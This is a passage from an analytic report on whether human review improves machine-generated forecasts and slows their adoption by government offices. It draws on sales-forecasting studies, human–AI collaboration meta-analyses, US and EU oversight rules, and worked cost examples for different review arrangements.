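*Effective forecasting and judgmental adjustments*, an analysis of more than 60,000 forecasts from four companies, reports that planners' changes improved accuracy on average in three of the four. Larger changes tended to bring larger improvements, and small ones often reduced accuracy. Size may matter because planners need a stronger reason to make a large change. A planner who cuts a forecast by 2% may just be tinkering, while one who cuts it by half may have heard that a big customer is leaving.

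Fildes and colleagues found only weak evidence that planners made effective use of relevant information the software lacked. Planners seemed to respond instead to irrelevant or less informative cues, so we can't conclude that most large changes are broken-leg cases.

Another large dataset seems to contradict the advice to prefer large changes. *What drives the relevance and quality of experts' adjustment to model-based forecasts?* (Franses and Legerstee, 2007) studied 25 months of forecasts at a drug company. Its head office sent statistical forecasts to managers in 35 countries, who almost always changed them. Smaller adjustments were associated with better accuracy, although some very large ones helped.

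Part of the conflict may come from how Franses and Legerstee measured the size of an adjustment. They multiplied the model's forecast by an estimate of how closely the manager usually followed it, which averaged between 0.3 and 0.4, and then subtracted the result from the manager's forecast. A manager who usually ignored the model could therefore appear to have made a large adjustment even when she left its forecast unchanged. Their finding is stronger evidence against routinely replacing the model's forecasts than against occasionally making a large correction.

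The drug company's managers knew something useful. For forecasts one month ahead, their contributions had a significant positive relationship with sales in 85 of 171 combinations of country and product category, after allowing for the model's forecast, and a significant negative relationship in only 12. Yet their final forecasts had larger errors on average than the model's, which suggests that they often gave good information too much weight. They also tended to count information twice by reacting to recent sales that the model had already used.

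Software can correct some of these habits. Fildes and colleagues found that correcting the planners' adjusted forecasts for bias made them more accurate. For instance, if a planner usually raises forecasts by twice as much as she should, the company can halve her next increase. This still uses what she knows but reduces the effect of her optimism.

### When managers have a reason to interfere

*How human intervention can improve predictive analytics' performance*, an article in FM magazine, describes managers who did almost exactly what the worked example warns against. They worked for a car-parts retailer that used a model to choose which parts each store should stock. In the product category studied, managers overrode about 48% of the model's recommendations. They probably shouldn't have overridden it in 38% of all decisions, which leaves about 10% in which the override was good. In another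 10%, they accepted a recommendation that they might have improved.

If every decision was either right or wrong, these figures imply that the model alone was right about 80% of the time and that the managers caught about half of its errors. But they also overturned nearly half of its correct recommendations, far above the 12.5% limit, so only 53% of the final decisions were right.

The article's conclusions are more favorable to managers than this arithmetic. It found that managers improved decisions about new products, which have little sales history, and products with volatile demand. Its categories are also estimates, since nobody can observe the sales of a part that a store didn't stock. The figures are still a good reason to limit overrides to cases where managers have an advantage.

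Pressure from other people made some overrides worse. Independent store owners wanted to spend less on stock and suspected that the model was a sales ploy. When managers overrode the model for these stores, 37% of the changes were downward, compared with 7% for stores the company owned. Downward changes improved the forecasts in Fildes and colleagues' sales data, but here they often removed products that would probably have sold. A government reviewer might face similar pressure from a programme officer whose field has received a low score.

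Revilla, Saenz and colleagues (2023) reached a different conclusion about when people help. In *Human–Artificial Intelligence Collaboration in Prediction*, they studied demand forecasts for about 1,888 products that a multinational supplier sold to a Chinese online retailer. Human involvement helped most when the forecasts looked further ahead and uncertainty was low. It helped least, and could make forecasts worse, when horizons were short and uncertainty was high. This is hard to reconcile with the car-parts managers' success with volatile products, unless those managers had local information that the supplier's staff lacked.

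*Expertise, credibility of system forecasts and integration methods in judgmental demand forecasting* (2017), a smaller field study of 31 experts from four companies, found that overrides did best when the expert knew a lot and the software's forecast was weak and needed correction. In those conditions, overrides also beat a simple average of the expert's and the software's forecasts. An office will find it hard to recognise those conditions before the outcome is known, especially since experts may overestimate their own expertise.

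### People and AI together

Experiments with AI have produced similar results over a wider range of tasks. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured how well people and the AI did separately and together. In more than 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output, the arrangement that officials in the IDA study wanted.

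The table gives the average differences in performance. They are in standard deviations, so 0.2 is small and 0.5 is moderate.

| Comparison | Average difference |
| --- | --- |
| People with AI, compared with people alone | +0.64 |
| People with AI, compared with whichever was better alone | −0.23 |
| The same comparison, where people were better than the AI | +0.46 |
| The same comparison, where the AI was better than people | −0.54 |

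If a forecasting tool is better than an agency's analysts, adding it to the team could improve the agency's forecasts even if the analysts' review makes the tool's own forecasts less accurate. The agency could then wrongly conclude that human review works. To find out whether review helps, it has to score the tool's original forecasts too.

One group of researchers ran the same kind of experiment with fake hotel reviews and with photographs of birds. The AI alone was right 73% of the time on both tasks. On the hotel reviews, people were right 55% of the time alone and 69% with the AI's help, which was still worse than the AI alone. On the birds, they were right 81% of the time alone and 90% with the AI's help. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI. If so, review works best when an office's staff already forecast well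 on their own and so need the machine least.

In the 2025 season, National Hurricane Center forecasters could consult Google DeepMind's model, but their forecasts of Atlantic storm tracks up to three days ahead were less accurate than the model's. They may do better as they gain experience with AI models.

The results also depended on the type of task. When people with AI chose from a fixed set of options, they did worse than the better of people or AI alone, by 0.27 standard deviations. When they created something, such as a text or an image, they did 0.19 standard deviations better, although this gain could be due to chance. Accepting or rejecting a forecast is a choice between options, while writing a briefing about it is a creative task, so an analyst may add more by explaining a forecast than by correcting it.

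### Automation bias and rare errors

Reviewers with automation bias interfere too little, unlike the car-parts managers, who interfered too much. Vaccaro and colleagues describe how people can treat an AI's suggestion as a strong guideline and stop looking for more information.

Reviewers can miss important fields even if they never approve a bad forecast. If a tool like FUSE ranks thousands of technical areas and an analyst reads the top 50, she can remove the ones that don't belong, but she won't notice an important field ranked 4,000th unless she looks for it elsewhere. A record of her overrides might look excellent because it would leave out everything she never saw.

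Even a diligent reviewer has difficulty catching rare errors. She might doubt 80% of a machine's wrong forecasts and 10% of its correct ones, and overturn every forecast she doubts. If the machine is right 80% of the time, she corrects 16 errors in every 100 forecasts and introduces 8, so accuracy rises to 88%. If the machine is right 95% of the time, she corrects 4 errors and introduces 9.5, so accuracy falls to 89.5%.

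About 70% of the reviewer's doubts about the better machine are mistaken. If she learns this from experience, she may sensibly start to ignore her doubts, but she will then miss the errors she used to catch. Ignoring her doubts improves accuracy most of the time, but it can become automation bias when she ignores strong evidence as well as weak suspicions.

An office could help the reviewer tell wrong forecasts from correct ones by requiring her, before she overturns a forecast, to name a specific fact that contradicts it and that the tool lacked. She might then catch only 40% of the errors and overturn 1% of the correct forecasts. She would miss more errors than before, but with a machine that is right 95% of the time, her review would raise accuracy to about 96%.

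Reviewers also get little practice at catching errors. An office that gets 20 forecasts a year from a machine that is right 95% of the time can expect one error a year.

### Learning from outcomes

Most experiments on people and AI give participants little chance to learn which cases the AI gets wrong. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2025) re-examines the 74 papers behind the 2024 meta-analysis. The typical study had one session of about 30 tasks, with no practice. Only 10 of the 74 papers included conditions in which participants found out whether they had been right.

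In studies without this feedback, people working with AI did worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI, by 0.17 standard deviations, while in studies with feedback they did better by 0.12. Neither figure is clearly different from zero, and the evidence for a difference between them is tentative.

The gap was larger when the AI explained its answers. With explanations, the combination did worse by 0.31 standard deviations without feedback and better by 0.30 with it, though the second estimate is uncertain because it comes from only 24 of the 370 results. Explanations give people clues about when the AI is wrong, but people need to see outcomes to learn which clues matter. This could be part of the reason explanations did so little in the apartment and review experiments, although participants in the review experiments did receive feedback.

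No study in the collection compared people who received feedback with similar people who did not, so other differences between the studies could explain the result. In three studies with data on every task, Berger and colleagues found that participants learned to side with the AI when it was better, but only if they had informative signals to learn from.

Technology offices resemble the studies without feedback, since their reviewers may wait years to learn whether a forecast was right. The offices could give reviewers practice on old forecasts whose outcomes are known, as long as the reviewers don't recognise the forecasts. This would teach reviewers where a tool went wrong, but the lessons could be out of date if the developer has since changed the tool.

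### Combining forecasts without overriding them

An office can get a forecast from both the analyst and the machine and use software to combine them, instead of letting either one determine the final forecast.

Suppose a model's cost forecasts typically miss by 10% and an analyst's by 12%, and neither tends to guess too high or too low. If their errors are unrelated, the average of the two forecasts typically misses by about 7.8%, which is half the square root of 10² + 12². The analyst improves the result, despite being less accurate, because her errors partly cancel the model's. If the errors have a correlation of 0.9, the average misses by about 10.7%, so the model alone is more accurate. The average is more accurate than the model only if the correlation is below 0.65.

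According to the survey *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026), a weaker forecaster whose errors are unrelated to those of the group can add more than a stronger one that duplicates what the group already has. This also applies when an office chooses between two programs. An analyst who reads the machine's forecast before making her own may add less to the group, because the machine's errors can influence hers.

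IARPA tested combined human and machine forecasts after its work on FUSE and prediction markets. IARPA's *Hybrid Forecasting Competition* describes nearly three years of research, completed in May 2020, and reports a 10% increase in accuracy over a human-only baseline.

*Hybrid forecasting of geopolitical events* (Benjamin, Morstatter and colleagues, 2023) describes an eight-month trial of SAGE, one of the systems in the competition. In the trial, 1,085 people forecast the answers to 398 questions on subjects such as exchange rates, flu cases and deaths in battle. Some participants saw only historical data, while others also saw a statistical model's forecast and could decide how much to use it. SAGE then combined the human and machine forecasts, giving more weight to forecasters with a good record and to more recent forecasts, and adjusting for overconfidence.

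The combined system was more accurate than a baseline with no machine forecasts. Skilled forecasters who saw the machine's forecasts also did better than those who saw only historical data. These results are good evidence that machines can improve human forecasts, but weaker evidence that human review improves machine forecasts, because the main comparison was with people working alone.

People were also essential to SAGE because only about 45% of the questions had a clear series of past figures that a model could extend. For the rest, the models either covered very few questions or performed poorly. So on many questions, people supplied the only useful forecast rather than correcting a good one from a model.

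Language models can now attempt questions that have no such series. In an early trial from 2024, which *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* summarises, help from an AI assistant improved people's forecasts even when the researchers had told the assistant to be overconfident. The trial didn't establish why, but people may have benefited from thinking through the question with an assistant, even one that gave them bad probabilities.

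More recently, *AIA Forecaster* (Alur, Stadie and colleagues, 2025) tested the investment firm Bridgewater's language-model system on 1,610 questions from a prediction market. The system was slightly less accurate than the market's consensus, but combining the two gave better forecasts than the consensus alone. However, Bridgewater was evaluating its own product, and the questions came from busy markets where many people had already bet on the answer. Few technology forecasts would have such a strong human forecast to combine with.

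The system also shows how a reviewer could work. It runs several AI agents on each question and then reconciles their forecasts. When Alur and colleagues had a language model read the forecasts and choose a final probability, the result was substantially less accurate than a simple average because the model gave too much weight to outliers. They got better results from a supervising model that looked for disagreements between the agents and searched for facts that could settle them. Human reviewers may not make the same mistakes, but an office could also ask them to find and settle disagreements. If an analyst and a tool disagree about a battery forecast because they assume different lithium prices, it is more useful to check the price than to debate the forecast.

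A formula can correct some forecasting errors without human review. Alur and colleagues found that language models' forecasts are too close to 50%, so an event with a true probability of 85% might get a forecast of 60%. They corrected this with a formula that moves probabilities away from 50%. A person making the same correction case by case would be slower and less consistent.

However, the right formula depends on the subject. In the CUSP tests of scientific forecasting, language models were overconfident about whether an advance would happen, so pushing their probabilities further from 50% would have made those forecasts worse. To know which correction to use, an office would need past forecasts on its own subject whose outcomes are known.

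The review *Hybrid Intelligence Forecasting* reports that combining people and machines often improves accuracy across methods and settings. It also finds significant gaps in research on how to manage correlated errors, match trust to performance and keep people and machines learning from each other.

### Applying the evidence to technology forecasts

The advice to favour downward changes works in sales because planners tend to be too optimistic, but it is unlikely to apply to technology forecasts. Experts who forecast energy costs expected too little progress, so a reviewer with their views would raise a model's cost forecasts and usually make them worse. An office needs to find out whether its own reviewers tend to be too optimistic or too pessimistic.

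Broken-leg cases are probably more useful for near-term forecasts than for distant ones. A factory fire this month may decide whether a product launches next year, but few facts that an analyst knows in 2026 will decide whether a technology exists in 2045. Revilla and colleagues found that people helped most at longer horizons, but only when uncertainty was low, and long horizons in retail are much shorter than 20 years. Technology forecasts are usually both distant and uncertain, so the study's main finding offers little guidance on them.

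The effect of review on accuracy may depend less on the subject than on whether the reviewer or the machine forecasts better alone, which varies between tools. Simple statistical models beat experts at forecasting energy costs, so a reviewer should probably change such a model's forecasts only for a specific, decisive reason. The language models in the CUSP tests were no better than chance at predicting whether a scientific advance would happen. If a machine is right half the time, any reviewer who does better than chance will improve its forecasts, but the office could simply ask her to make the forecasts herself.

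Offices can't easily prove that their own overrides help. If the true share of correct overrides were 70%, an office would need about 47 resolved overrides to show reliably that more than half are right, by the same conventions as the earlier calculations. An office with 20 forecasts a year that overrides one in ten would need more than 23 years to collect that many. Several offices could collect enough sooner by pooling their records, provided each one saved the machine's original forecast, the change and the reason for it.

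## Whether required human review slows adoption

How much human review slows adoption depends partly on whether a rule requires it. An office can stop reviewing a tool's forecasts if the review takes too long or catches too few errors, unless a rule requires the review, in which case it must keep reviewing or give up the tool. The officials who told IDA they wanted a human in the loop were describing how they preferred to work.

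### US intelligence rules

ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (Directive 203, 2015) requires analysts in the US intelligence agencies to describe the data and methods behind their judgments, explain their uncertainty, consider alternatives and deliver their analysis in time for readers to act on it. The directive doesn't mention AI or require anyone to approve a machine's forecast. But an analyst who bases a judgment on a forecast has to describe the method behind it. This is hard if the tool doesn't show how it works, so transparency is close to an obligation in intelligence reports.

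The directive also requires analysts to express a forecast's likelihood in set terms, such as "unlikely" for anything from 20% to 45%. In the earlier battery example, preparing was worthwhile only if the chance was above 25%. An official who read only "unlikely" couldn't tell whether the forecast was above 25%.

Newer intelligence rules address AI directly, but they mostly cover who manages it. Under ODNI's *ICD 505*, from January 2025, each agency's chief AI officer oversees its work on AI. The Intelligence Community's ethics principles call for human judgment to temper technological guidance, especially when an action could deprive people of constitutional rights, which a forecast of battery prices is unlikely to do.

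A White House framework from 2024 came closer to regulating forecasts. Breaking Defense (2024) reported that it required human oversight for some uses of AI, but asked for "sufficient warnings" to the reader when analysis was based solely on AI output. Labeling the analysis would meet that second requirement without anyone having to approve it.

In June 2026, President Trump replaced the memorandum behind that framework. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) blames "undue bureaucracy" under earlier administrations for slowing AI adoption but gives no evidence that human review caused the delay. It orders a new policy on AI in national security systems within 90 days, along with a classified annex. Agency heads and commanders remain accountable, and people must be able to monitor an AI system's operation and results and correct it when necessary. Officials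 can do this without approving each output in advance.

### The "principal basis" test

The main rules for civilian agencies come from the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB). OMB's *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), also known as M-25-21, requires human oversight of "high-impact" AI. AI is high-impact when its output is a principal basis for a decision with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on interests such as people's rights and safety, their access to government programmes, and strategic assets. Agencies must also test high-impact AI before using it, assess its likely effects and train its operators.

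The memorandum exempts small pilots if the agency's chief AI officer approves them. That officer can also waive a requirement that would make the risks worse or seriously impede critical operations. Even for high-impact AI, OMB doesn't require a person to approve every output. It gives the example of a safety mechanism that has to act immediately to prevent harm.

Several of the offices in the IDA study fall outside these rules. Intelligence agencies such as the CIA don't have to follow the practices for high-impact AI. The Government Accountability Office isn't an "agency" under the memorandum's definition, and the memorandum doesn't cover AI that is part of a national security system. The rules would apply to the Energy Information Administration, the two health agencies and the export-control bureau, but a forecast that a phrase will become more common is unlikely to be a principal basis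 for any of their decisions. A tool's output might be a principal basis if a health institute rejected a grant application mainly because the tool had given the application's field a low score.

*Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Federal Hiring Process* (2026) explains how the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), which sets rules for federal employment, would apply this test to hiring. The result depends on what actually justifies the decision. If software summarises an application and an official then reads the documents and reaches an independent conclusion, the summary generally isn't a principal basis for the decision. But the summary is a principal basis if the official merely repeats the software's reasons, even if the official formally approved the result.

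OPM's guidance covers only hiring, and OPM notes that its assessments aren't official OMB determinations. If OMB took the same view of forecasts, a manager who copied a tool's ranking and reasons into a funding memo couldn't avoid the rules by signing it. An agency that used a tool for decisions with significant effects could then either have staff examine each case independently, which takes time whenever they use the tool, or treat the tool as high-impact and do much of the work before using it.

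### The EU AI Act

*Humans in the loop* (Wagner, Kuebler and Zalnieriute, 2025) lists the EU AI Act among the rules that require human oversight of high-risk applications. Under Article 14 of the Act, developers must design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them. Overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, stay alert to automation bias and disregard or reverse an output. The article's requirement that two people confirm a result before anyone acts on it applies only to certain biometric identification systems.

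The Act's high-risk categories include uses in hiring, law enforcement and migration, but not predicting which technologies will emerge. The Act also exempts systems that governments use only for military, defence or national security purposes. The high-risk duties were due to apply from August 2026, but *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (*The National Law Review*, 2026) reports that an amending law postponed them to December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others.

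None of these public rules requires a person to approve a technology forecast that only informs policy. If review slows the use of such forecasts, the offices have mostly imposed the delay on themselves, so they can change it.

### How long review takes

Suppose a tool sends an office 400 alerts a month and an analyst needs two hours to check each one. Checking them all takes 800 hours a month, or five full-time analysts working 160 hours each. If only 20 of the alerts matter, the office spends 40 hours on review for each useful alert.

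With only three analysts, the office can check 240 alerts a month, so the backlog grows by 160 each month. After six months, 960 alerts are waiting. If the analysts take them in order, a new alert will wait four months before anyone reads it.

Delays can be long even when an office has enough analysts on average, because alerts don't arrive at regular intervals. In the simplest mathematical model of a queue, if an analyst takes two hours per alert, the average wait is two hours when the analyst is busy half the time and 18 hours when the analyst is busy 90% of the time. An office that wants quick review therefore has to pay for analysts who are sometimes idle.

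More capable tools could add to the work of human review. The National Academies' *A Decadal Survey of the Social and Behavioral Sciences* (2019) describes a future system in which AI agents search for information, suggest hypotheses and draft reports for intelligence analysts. The analysts would rate the relevance of the information, the usefulness of the displays and the quality of the hypotheses, then review the drafts. The agents would save time on searching, but each rating and review would take some of the analysts' attention.

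Britain's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl) estimates that processing all the information now available would take millions of analysts. Using software to read it would be pointless if people had to check everything the software read. In Dstl's *Human-centred ways of working with AI in intelligence analysis* (2023), some analysts compared working with AI to babysitting a "narrow-minded genius".

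There is little direct evidence of how much review delays the use of forecasts. None of the offices in the IDA study regularly used an automated technology forecast, so the researchers couldn't observe whether review slowed its use. Dstl tried to measure how AI affected analysts' work and found experiments less helpful than it had hoped, partly because nobody knows what would have happened if people had decided differently.

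### Control as a reason to use a tool

Review may also persuade people to use a tool. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey tested this in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (2018), a follow-up to their experiments on how people react to a model's mistakes. Participants predicted how well high-school students had done on a standardised maths test, with a bonus for accuracy. They could use their own forecasts or those of a statistical model, which the researchers told them was imperfect.

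In one experiment, about a third of participants chose the model when they had to accept its forecasts unchanged. About three-quarters chose it when they could move each forecast by up to 10 percentiles, and almost as many did when they could change 10 of the 20 forecasts as much as they liked.

Another experiment varied how much participants could adjust the model's forecasts. About 70% of those allowed to move them by up to 10, 5 or 2 percentiles chose to use the model, compared with just under half of those who couldn't change them. People evidently wanted some control but didn't much mind how little. Those who could adjust the forecasts were also more accurate, because more of them used the model.

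These participants were choosing between a model and their own judgment, and they had no superiors to answer to. An official choosing between a tool and a trusted specialist may care less about being able to adjust the tool's forecasts. Still, the result suggests that an office could make a tool more acceptable by letting officials adjust its forecasts, without giving up much.

Limiting the size of changes to a forecast also limits how much they can reduce its accuracy. If a tool's probabilities are well calibrated, moving each one by an amount d for no good reason raises the average Brier score by d². Such a change therefore adds 0.01 if it is 10 percentage points and 0.0025 if it is 5.

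Suppose a tool's Brier score is 0.18 and the specialists' is 0.22, and officials use each source half the time. The average score is 0.20. If being allowed to change the tool's forecasts by 5 percentage points leads officials to use it 70% of the time, the average improves to about 0.194, even if their changes are uninformative. If they make uninformative changes of 10 percentage points, the average is about 0.199, so the changes cancel nearly all of the benefit of using the tool more.

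But a strict limit would prevent the most useful corrections, such as a large cut after a manufacturer goes bankrupt. In the sales data, small changes often made forecasts worse, so the kind of control that gains people's acceptance may do little for accuracy. An office could let analysts make small changes freely but ask for evidence before they make a large one.

### A forecast that Google didn't use

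In *Humans-in-the-loop forecasting*, Thomas Olavson, who led a forecasting team at Google, describes a case in which human review made a forecast usable. He says Google used to buy server parts based on forecasts from internal customers such as Search and YouTube. The forecasts were too high overall and often wrong about which parts the company would need. Google ended up with too much stock but still delivered servers late.

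Olavson's team spent several quarters building a statistical forecast that ran without human involvement. Google never used it, because meeting delivery targets with it would have required three times as much safety stock. Past demand had jumped when customers launched products or changed their machines. Customers often knew when the next jump was coming, but the model had to allow for one at any time.

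The team then compared the customers' forecasts with statistical ones and had customers, finance staff and operations staff agree on a final version every month. Safety stock fell by 40%, and deliveries improved.

Human review doesn't fully explain this result, because the team also changed what the model predicted, from demand for individual parts to the more stable demand for computing and storage. Olavson was describing his own team's work, and the good delivery record he gives for the fully automated version is hypothetical. But the case shows that an office can reject an automated forecast because acting on it would cost too much, rather than because managers distrust machines.

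### Oversight that legitimises bad tools

Required review might also make it too easy to adopt a bad tool. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green surveys 41 such policies and argues that people are mostly unable to do what the policies expect of them, such as noticing when an algorithm is wrong. He argues that the policies can then legitimise flawed algorithms, because an agency can answer criticism by pointing out that a person makes the final decision.

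For example, an agency might buy a forecasting tool that is right only half the time and have an analyst approve each forecast. If she has ten minutes per forecast and no information beyond the tool's output, she will probably accept nearly all of them. The agency's forecasts will still be right only about half the time, but its superiors may worry less because an analyst has signed each one.

Wagner and colleagues also warn against rubber-stamping. They suggest asking what options reviewers have, what information they see, whether they have enough time and how liable they are for the result. OPM refuses to count nominal approval, which addresses part of this problem. However, a record of an official's independent reasoning doesn't show that the official can catch the software's errors.

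Green would require agencies to justify using an algorithm at all, and to provide evidence that people can oversee it in the way the agency proposes. The public could review this case before the agency adopts the algorithm. A forecasting office could collect some of the evidence by planting errors in old forecasts and counting how many its reviewers find. If they find few, their approval is weak evidence that a forecast is sound.

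Much of Green's concern is with algorithms that affect individuals, such as those courts use to assess defendants. His requirements would be harder to justify for a tool that only suggests which research fields to look at. Agencies would also struggle to meet them for long-range forecasts, whose accuracy can take decades to prove. If applied strictly, the requirements could keep out good tools along with bad ones.

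### Four ways to organise review

An office can choose an arrangement between reviewing everything and reviewing nothing. The table compares four arrangements for the tool that sends 400 alerts a month, assuming that 60 alerts exceed the threshold and that a random sample contains 40. In the last arrangement, analysts spend six minutes looking at each alert and another three hours justifying each of 40 changes.

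| Arrangement | Analyst hours a month | Main weakness |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Review every alert | 800 | Backlogs and inattentive reviewers |
| Review alerts above a threshold | 120 | Nobody sees an important alert with a low score |
| Review a random sample | 80 | Most individual errors get through |
| Accept the machine's output unless an analyst justifies a change | 160 | Analysts may accept errors to avoid the extra work |

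A threshold should account for the cost of an error. In an earlier example, a reviewer raised a machine's accuracy from 80% to 88%, preventing 8 errors in every 100 reviews. If each review costs $200 of her time, preventing one error costs $2,500, so her review is worthwhile only for forecasts where an error would cost more than that. Olavson likewise recommends comparing the time people spend on a forecast with the money they save by improving it.

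Sampling is better at finding faults in the tool than at stopping individual errors. If 8 of the 400 monthly alerts are wrong, a random sample of 40 has a 57% chance of including at least one, and the chance rises to 92% over three months. An office could therefore discover a persistent fault fairly soon, but it would miss about seven of the eight errors each month.

Combining a threshold with sampling offsets some of the weaknesses of each. The office could review all 60 alerts above the threshold and 20 chosen at random from the rest, which would take 160 hours. The random alerts would show whether the threshold was excluding anything important. OPM similarly advises agencies to check AI summaries of job applications by sampling, with particular attention to decisions that would remove an applicant. The equivalent in forecasting is a very low score, like the zero that ARBITER gave quantum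 computing.

### Making people justify their departures

FM magazine's *How algorithms and human conversations can remove forecasts’ bias perception* (2021) reports that two companies have used machine forecasts to challenge human ones. Managers in large companies can have reasons to distort their forecasts. Early in the year, a manager who expects to beat a target may hide the surplus as a buffer against later problems. One who is falling behind may forecast optimistically to keep headquarters from intervening.

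At one of the companies, a chemical manufacturer, headquarters compared its business units' forecasts with an algorithm's. According to the study, this shifted the burden of proof to the units, which had to justify any difference. The company then discovered problems earlier and could act on them sooner. Here people had to supply the evidence, which is the reverse of what the Air Force respondents described.

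At the other company, an information technology firm, the headquarters forecasters talked at length with local managers about the future and included what they learned in the algorithm's calculations. These conversations were essential to convincing headquarters that the forecasts were unbiased. Both companies kept their local forecasts because local managers knew about recent events that the algorithms missed.

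Google asks for an explanation whenever a customer's forecast differs greatly from a statistical one. Everyone involved has to understand the explanation before they approve a final forecast. Sometimes they accept that the customer knows about a coming change, and sometimes the data scientists correct the model. The burden of proof falls on whoever can explain the disagreement, whether that is the customer or the data scientists.

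These cases show that organisations can move the burden of proof, but not that doing so makes forecasts more accurate. The FM magazine article gives no accuracy figures for either company. Headquarters could also require explanations from its business units, and it learned within a year whether they were right. A technology office would wait much longer to find out, and might not have a senior official willing to enforce the rule.

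The machine's forecast should be the default only if it is at least as accurate as the analysts'. A statistical model of the cost of an established energy technology might meet that standard, but the language models that did no better than chance at predicting scientific advances would not. The justification required to override a forecast should also be short, because an analyst who has to write three pages may let a forecast stand even when she knows it is wrong.

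### Urgent alerts

One of the export-control bureau's respondents suggested an alert on foreign acquisitions. If an analyst had to approve each alert, another sale could go through in the meantime. The bureau would do better to send alerts immediately to the staff who follow the relevant sector, label them as unreviewed, and check a sample afterwards.

A false alert sent this way takes up some staff time, while a sale the system misses may be impossible to reverse. The bureau should still require a person to examine the evidence before it takes a serious step, such as imposing new controls. Olavson says there is no time for human review of forecasts that change at least daily, so the office has to rely on testing the system beforehand and monitoring it afterwards.

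### Long-range funding decisions

A research agency deciding which fields to fund can review every forecast. If it considers 20 fields a year and spends 16 hours on each, the review takes 320 hours, or two months of one analyst's time. The analyst's salary for those two months is a small expense if the agency is distributing millions of dollars.

For established technologies with a long history of costs, the agency could start from a model's forecast and ask its specialists to justify any large departure. For basic research, where neither the model nor the specialists may have a useful track record, it makes more sense to treat their forecasts equally and investigate the differences, as Google does.

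The agency could also follow Google in using several forecasts based on different assumptions. To plan its data centres years ahead, Google may forecast demand from revenue growth, from past use of computing and storage, and from past use of data-centre power capacity. Olavson argues against giving managers all three forecasts and letting them choose. The data scientist is responsible for getting everyone to agree on the best forecast, and the differences between the forecasts help show which assumptions matter most.

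A few weeks of review make little difference to a forecast for 2040, but they can delay its use by a year if they make the agency miss its annual budget deadline. The agency should therefore start the review early enough to meet that deadline and decide in advance which forecast it will use if the specialists haven't finished.
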